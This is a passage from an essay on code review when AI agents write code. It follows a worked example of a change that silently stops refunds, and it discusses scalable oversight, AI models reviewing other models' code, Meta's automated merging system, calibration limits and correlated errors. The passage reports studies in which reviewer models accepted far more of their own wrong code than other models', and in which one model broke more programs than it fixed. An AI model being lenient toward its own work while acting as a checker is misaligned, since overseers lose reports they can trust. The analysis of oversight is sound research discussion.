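In *Bring Receipts*, Grebenyuk (2026) wants agents to prove that a change works, with evidence a person can check in a minute. The agent has to reproduce the bug without the fix, and stops if it can't. It then provides before-and-after screenshots and, where the logic allows it, tests that fail without the fix. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team also has Codex run the application and record one video of the bug and another of the repaired version.

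Such evidence catches slips that a reader might overlook, but it can also make a wrong intention more convincing. For the `open_orders` change, the screenshots would show a packing list with cancelled orders and then one without them. Grebenyuk also has agents check other areas that the change could affect. Running the refund job would expose the problem, but an agent with no information about the job has no reason to run it.

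### Staged release

In a staged release, a team first uses the new version for a small share of its users or orders, watches for trouble, and then extends or withdraws the release. Unlike most other checks, this can expose a problem that nobody foresaw. For example, the bookkeeper's script will read the new list even if nobody remembers that the script exists.

Someone still has to notice the result. The refund job finishes without an error, so a monitor that counts crashes won't show the problem. A monitor that tracks the daily total of refunds would show the drop, but someone has to think to set it up.

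A small trial may also contain too few unusual cases. Suppose customers cancel 20 orders a day and the new version handles a random 5% of all orders. The chance that it receives no cancelled orders on the first day is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After five days the chance of having received none is below 1%, but the customers affected by then may not have complained yet.

Staged release makes most sense when mistakes are easy to reverse. The shop, for example, can pay its refunds late. Lopopolo's team merges changes with few mandatory checks because it finds mistakes easy to fix and delays damaging, which is reasonable for an internal test product. A failed Ariane 5 launch could not be undone, and a trial would not have exposed Debian's weak keys, because they looked random.

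### Asking the author, or somebody who knows

The programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review*, would like a check that prompts, "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?" That would catch an agent misreading its instructions, but not a mistake in the instructions themselves.

Reviewers also have less time for such conversations. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that the share of changes reviewed by a person within 24 hours fell. *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation* quotes a developer who refuses to spend half an hour interrogating an author to learn what a PR is about.

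Rachel Laycock of the software consultancy Thoughtworks suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. Martinelli (2026), in *Shift Left Needs Artifacts, Not Just Conversations*, lists Laycock's alternatives, which include designing together and exploring different solutions before building one. At the shop, describing the packing-list problem to the team in advance would have given the colleague who knew about the refunds a chance to object. Martinelli agrees with Laycock but adds that a conversation alone is soon lost, so the team should also produce something that lasts.

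A project can also send the change to a reviewer who knows the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* makes choosing the reviewer a separate stage of its proposed process. A simple method is to look for people who have changed or reviewed the same file. For `open_orders`, that could find a veteran, but not a finance team that has never worked on the file.

The team could fill this gap by recording whom to consult, instead of everything those people know. "Check with finance before changing this" takes one line, and asking can bring out facts that finance never thought to mention. This stops working if those people leave or have too many changes waiting for their answer.

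Knowledgeable reviewers can contribute even when they can't name a missing fact. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) argues that an experienced engineer's confusion about a change is itself a finding, because the code may be too complex or its purpose unclear. He thinks a language model can't give this signal, since it can always process the code. This claim may be too strong, because a model can report that a purpose is unclear. But a maintainer's confusion also shows that the change doesn't fit what they know of the project, and a model without that knowledge can't give that signal.

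### Which remedy reaches the missing fact

The table applies these remedies to the three places where the refund job might be.

| Remedy | In the shop's repository | In the finance team's repository | A script that one colleague remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record or instruction file | Yes, if current | Yes, if current | Only if the colleague has written it down |
| Search or dependency index | Yes | Only if it covers both repositories | No |
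| Rule inference | No, the rule applies once | No | No |
| The author's own test | No | No | No |
| An older test by someone who knew | Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone had to remember the script |
| Running the changed program | If the run includes the refund job | If the run includes finance's system | Very unlikely |
| Staged release | If someone monitors refunds | If someone monitors refunds | If someone monitors refunds |
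| Asking the author | If the author then searches | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A reviewer who knows | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the team picks that colleague |

Search is the best place to start for a fact in the repository, because it needs no preparation and can't go out of date. If the fact is in another repository, wider access and an index help a company more than longer instruction files, since the index can draw on the code itself. Finding such facts is mostly an engineering problem, and better tools should make it easier.

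A fact that only one colleague remembers is harder to bring into a review. Every written remedy requires that colleague to have thought of the fact beforehand, and choosing them as the reviewer requires the team to know they have something to add. Staged release requires neither, but it finds the problem only after some customers have missed their refunds.

A failure at least reveals the unwritten fact. Lopopolo's team turns review comments and user-reported bugs into documentation or automatic checks. If the shop had likewise added a test after the first missed refunds, that test would fail when the next developer tried to tidy `open_orders`.

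## What this means for leaving oversight to models

The colleague who remembers the bookkeeper's script can review one change but not every change, because AI agents now write code faster than the people who know a project can read it. Many teams therefore use models to check code that models wrote. AI safety researchers see this as an early case of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to make people's ability to check AI systems grow as fast as the systems' output. Whether it works depends partly on what information the checking model lacks.

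### More code than people can read

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change that a person merged at Meta had about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier (up 105.9%). Changes per developer also rose 51%, mostly due to AI agents, so the number of lines to review per developer roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for a reviewer.

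Developers at other companies also use agents heavily, as they do at Meta. JetBrains Research (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of it from start to finish. The figure is rough because the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. For now, AI review mostly seems to supplement human review, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

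*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 248,641 GitHub PRs that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer, only 8.8% of the agent-written PRs it identified. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 84% of those 248,641 PRs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found far more review in repositories that receive PRs from both agents and people, where 71% of the agent-written PRs had a recorded review. Agents were the only reviewers in 58% of those reviewed PRs. Both studies can only count reviews that leave a trace, so the share of agent-written code that AI reviews across all software is uncertain.

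*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI.

### The case for AI review

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's reviewer, argue that nobody can assume a code-writing model is correct, so its work needs checking. Code review is a convenient place to check it because developers already use and trust code review. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every PR within OpenAI and more than 100,000 PRs a day from outside the company. The team regards it as one of several layers of protection.

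In a talk about the same work, Trębacz described an "oh no zone" that people enter when code grows faster than their attention and they no longer have reliable control. One danger is errors in individual changes, and another is that people stop understanding what their software does. This loss of understanding would also make it harder to find knowledgeable reviewers later, because reviewing a file is one of the main ways people get to know it.

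Trębacz acknowledges that some context will always be missing, including the developer's exact intentions, so the reviewer has to make "calculated guesses". Checking those guesses can be slow. Several times she thought the model's comment on her code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of digging that it was right.

She also reports that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer, and warns that they might take a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy. A clean review means only that the model found nothing wrong in what it could read. If a model that knew nothing of the refund job approved the `open_orders` change, its approval would look like independent confirmation, even though the model was relying on the author's account of the change's purpose.

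The team reports, without figures, that fewer merged PRs later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer does more good than harm. But that number could fall even as more context-dependent defects get through, if the reviewer removes many obvious mistakes and people become less careful about the rest.

### Monperrus and Allspaw

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes ending mandatory human review of routine changes. He takes four goals of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve all of them faster and more cheaply than people.

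Monperrus also thinks having people review agents' code gives false assurance. The reviewer sees hundreds of lines that look right, the tests pass, and careful reading would take too long, so the reviewer approves. He would have a separate agent review the code, with people stepping in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

His source for the claim that such reviews become rubber stamps is the 2015 talk summary by Czerwonka and colleagues, which can't describe how people review code from today's agents. More recent evidence is mixed. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than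 on human-written code, and the maintainers METR recruited would have refused about half of the AI-written PRs that passed the tests. Reviewers who know a project and take the time can do more than approve code without examining it, though many lack the knowledge or the time.

Allspaw, who studies how engineers handle failures, replied to Monperrus in August 2026. He sees the paper as a case of the *substitution myth*, in which an author splits a person's work into functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and concludes that the person is unnecessary. He thinks this leaves out how people combine those functions and adapt to circumstances. He also says that the codebase is never the whole context. A reviewer may know that the service had an incident last Tuesday, that another team is about to retire an interface, or that the legal department no longer wants a certain field logged.

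These examples of implicit context don't all require a human reviewer. A company can give a model access to its incident reports and project plans, and the legal department can put its request in writing. Many human reviewers won't have heard about the logging field either. Only 18% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's impact on the architecture and what it might break. Allspaw's point is therefore a stronger argument for reviewers who know the project than for human reviewers in general.

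Allspaw also considers language models poor at spotting what is missing, whereas an experienced engineer can notice that an interface has changed but the error handling hasn't. A model that can search may find the gap if other code shows what belongs there. For example, if a new membership level is missing from the invoice module, the list of older levels in that module is a clue. But nothing in the shop's repository would show that the finance team expects a warning before anyone changes `open_orders`.

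Allspaw also values reviewers who ask whether a change is needed or whether it treats a symptom. That question could have saved the refunds even if the reviewer didn't know about them. The complaint concerned the warehouse's packing list, so a reviewer might have asked why the author didn't filter the orders there and leave the shared function alone. A newcomer or a model could ask that too. Preferring the narrower change allows for facts the reviewer doesn't know.

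Allspaw argues that people review more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements. It is also unclear who would feel responsible in a fully automated process. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. However, the person who requested the `open_orders` change knew about the packing list but nothing about the refunds.

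### What Meta lets through without a person

Meta has put part of Monperrus's proposal into practice. Its system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A change goes to a person unless it passes fixed rules, risk scoring by a machine-learning model, and a review by a language model.

Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often, and engineers reverted them a third as often. As Adams and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it was designed to select the safest changes. A tersely worded footnote about the incidents that did occur is more informative. It seems to mean that experts examined all of them and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any. If so, having people review the changes RADAR handled would have added little protection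 against incidents.

RADAR also relies on records of past trouble, which can partly replace a veteran's sense of which changes need close review. If one type of automated change has led to reverts or incidents, RADAR can require a person to be involved before merging more changes of that type, even when the latest one looks harmless. The language model doesn't have to understand what went wrong.

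The list of safe changes still depends on context. It includes removing dead code, which is code that nothing uses any more. But a reviewer without Meta's note about the "deprecated" values that stored data still needs could classify removing them as safe. The risk score or the tests might stop the change, but the language model would lack the information to reject it.

### Whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact

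Monperrus accepts that people should still handle "changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to", which concedes much of the argument about missing context. The team still has to recognise those changes, and it can't do so from a title such as "Exclude cancelled orders".

He suggests training reviewers to abstain when unsure and to give calibrated confidence estimates, so that judgments made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If five of 100 changes to shared functions break something outside the repository, and nothing the model can read distinguishes those five, it can put the risk at 5% for every change and be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 10% for human review, people would see none of the five, and lowering it to 1% would require them to read all 100.

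To do better, the model needs some sign that sets the five apart. Confusing code or a reverted change in the version history can provide one. Without one, a more capable model has no additional information to reason from.

A team can instead escalate changes by type, which doesn't require the model to detect that it lacks information. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules, database structures and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. This would cover changes to `open_orders` if somebody had marked the function as a shared interface. A rule about payment code would probably miss them, because the function deals with orders and nobody wrote down its connection to refunds.

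The reviewer could also state what it couldn't check. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes programs to check the work of other agents. If the available evidence can't show whether a requirement has been met, the agent must declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it. An AI code reviewer could write, "I could not check whether anything outside this repository uses this list." A colleague who knows about the refunds might see that line and speak up, which is less likely after a plain approval. But if the same sentence appears under every change to a shared function, people will soon skip it.

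### Whether checking is easier than writing

Delegating oversight to models is attractive partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A person may have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If code were also easier to check than to write, a fairly cheap model could supervise an expensive one.

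Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking a change is often easier than writing one, because a single well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change may require a broad search. That would explain why their reviewer needed so little computing time to find many of the known issues.

The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reaches the opposite conclusion about today's coding agents in *The Verification Horizon*. It argues that reliably checking a sophisticated solution is now harder than producing one. Every test or grading model only approximates what people want, and for tasks taken from GitHub, that may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or what maintainers expect. Some of the task descriptions the team examined referred to private Slack conversations, which a model solving the task couldn't read.

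Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different kinds of checking. Multiplying 89 by 97 settles the question only because everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. In code review, a checker has to find out what the project wants and then compare the code with it. The comparison can be quick if the reviewer already knows, for example, that level 2 customers get a discount and so can reject the condition "above 2" at a glance. Without a test oracle, a reviewer first has to find the shop's policy, which may take longer than writing the function did, and computing can't supply the policy if only the sales department knows it.

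In one of the Qwen Team's experiments, a model judged whether the tests for a coding task matched its description, and the team compared its verdicts with human ones. Giving the model a better oracle, the correct solution, raised its recall from 79% to 87% but slightly lowered its precision.

Mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem. A programmer can use a tool such as Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, to prove that code satisfies a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck moves to turning people's informal intentions into the right specification. Someone could write a valid proof that the new `open_orders` returns every order that is neither closed nor cancelled, but the refunds would still stop.

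Models also struggle to check code when missing knowledge isn't the main difficulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models review 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. The tasks came from real Python projects, and other models had checked the specifications against hidden tests. The reviewers could write and run tests. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three accepted fewer wrong implementations but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones.

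These were hard cases, since an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished. Reviewers would probably do better on an ordinary mix of mistakes. Still, the result suggests that unwritten facts don't explain every miss, because the models did little better than chance even though the desired behaviour was supposed to be in the specification.

The same study shows how much outside information can help. Agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code they had written, and on average completed 51% of the chains. When they were told "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. In a further test with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed, which suggests that a specific fact can help an agent that has misunderstood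 a project's requirements as much as several more attempts.

### What a second reviewer adds

To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes having several agents review a change and requiring them to agree. In the earlier illustration, which uses invented detection rates, 100 changes contained ten defects, and the newcomer missed 1.2 locally visible and 3.6 context-dependent ones. Suppose an AI reviewer then independently catches 90% of the remaining locally visible defects but lacks the same facts the newcomer lacked.

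| Defects that pass, per 100 changes | Locally visible (of 6) | Context-dependent (of 4) | Total | Context-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 75% |
| AI reviewer | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 86% |
| Newcomer and AI reviewer | 0.12 | 3.6 | 3.72 | 97% |
| Veteran | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 57% |
| Veteran and AI reviewer | 0.12 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 93% |

Adding the AI reviewer to the newcomer removes 90% of the remaining visible defects, but only 23% of all remaining defects. A third reviewer who is as good as the AI and lacks the same project knowledge would reduce the number of defects left from 3.72 to 3.61. Almost all of those would be defects that none of the three can recognise, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether such defects are present.

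On these numbers, Monperrus is right about some teams and wrong about others. Replacing a newcomer with the AI reviewer reduces the defects that get through review from 4.8 to 4.2. Replacing a veteran increases them from 2.8 to 4.2, even though the AI is better at finding visible mistakes. Keeping the veteran and adding the AI lets the fewest defects through.

When some of the facts the newcomer lacks are in files the AI can search, it is too pessimistic to assume that the AI lacks them all too. If half of the 3.6 context-dependent defects depend on such facts, and the AI catches 80% of that half, 2.16 remain. Together, the newcomer and the AI then miss about 2.3 defects, fewer than the veteran working alone.

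The assumption that the AI's misses are independent is probably too optimistic, at least when a model reviews other models' code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not fully apply to code review.

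Cuadron and Gupta looked for the same problem in code. The three strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected far less of their own correct code than of other models'. So they seem to have been more lenient towards their own work in general, whether or not it was correct. One possible reason is that a model interprets a request the same way when reviewing the code as it did when writing it.

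Having a different model review the work can help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. Song's records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete.

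Review by a second model can also make code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that received a programming problem and another model's solution, then returned a final version without running anything. The share of solutions that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's work, but fell from 91.4% to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, because GPT-5.5 broke more programs than it fixed.

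In both experiments, the reviewers could in principle find the mistakes from the material they were given. Song planted the errors in the texts, and Xiang and colleagues supplied the full problem statement. Under those conditions, a model with different strengths can notice what another one overlooked. But if neither model can access the deciding fact, it doesn't help that different companies trained them. For the refund bug, a weaker model that can search the finance team's repository could be a better second reviewer than the strongest model that can't.
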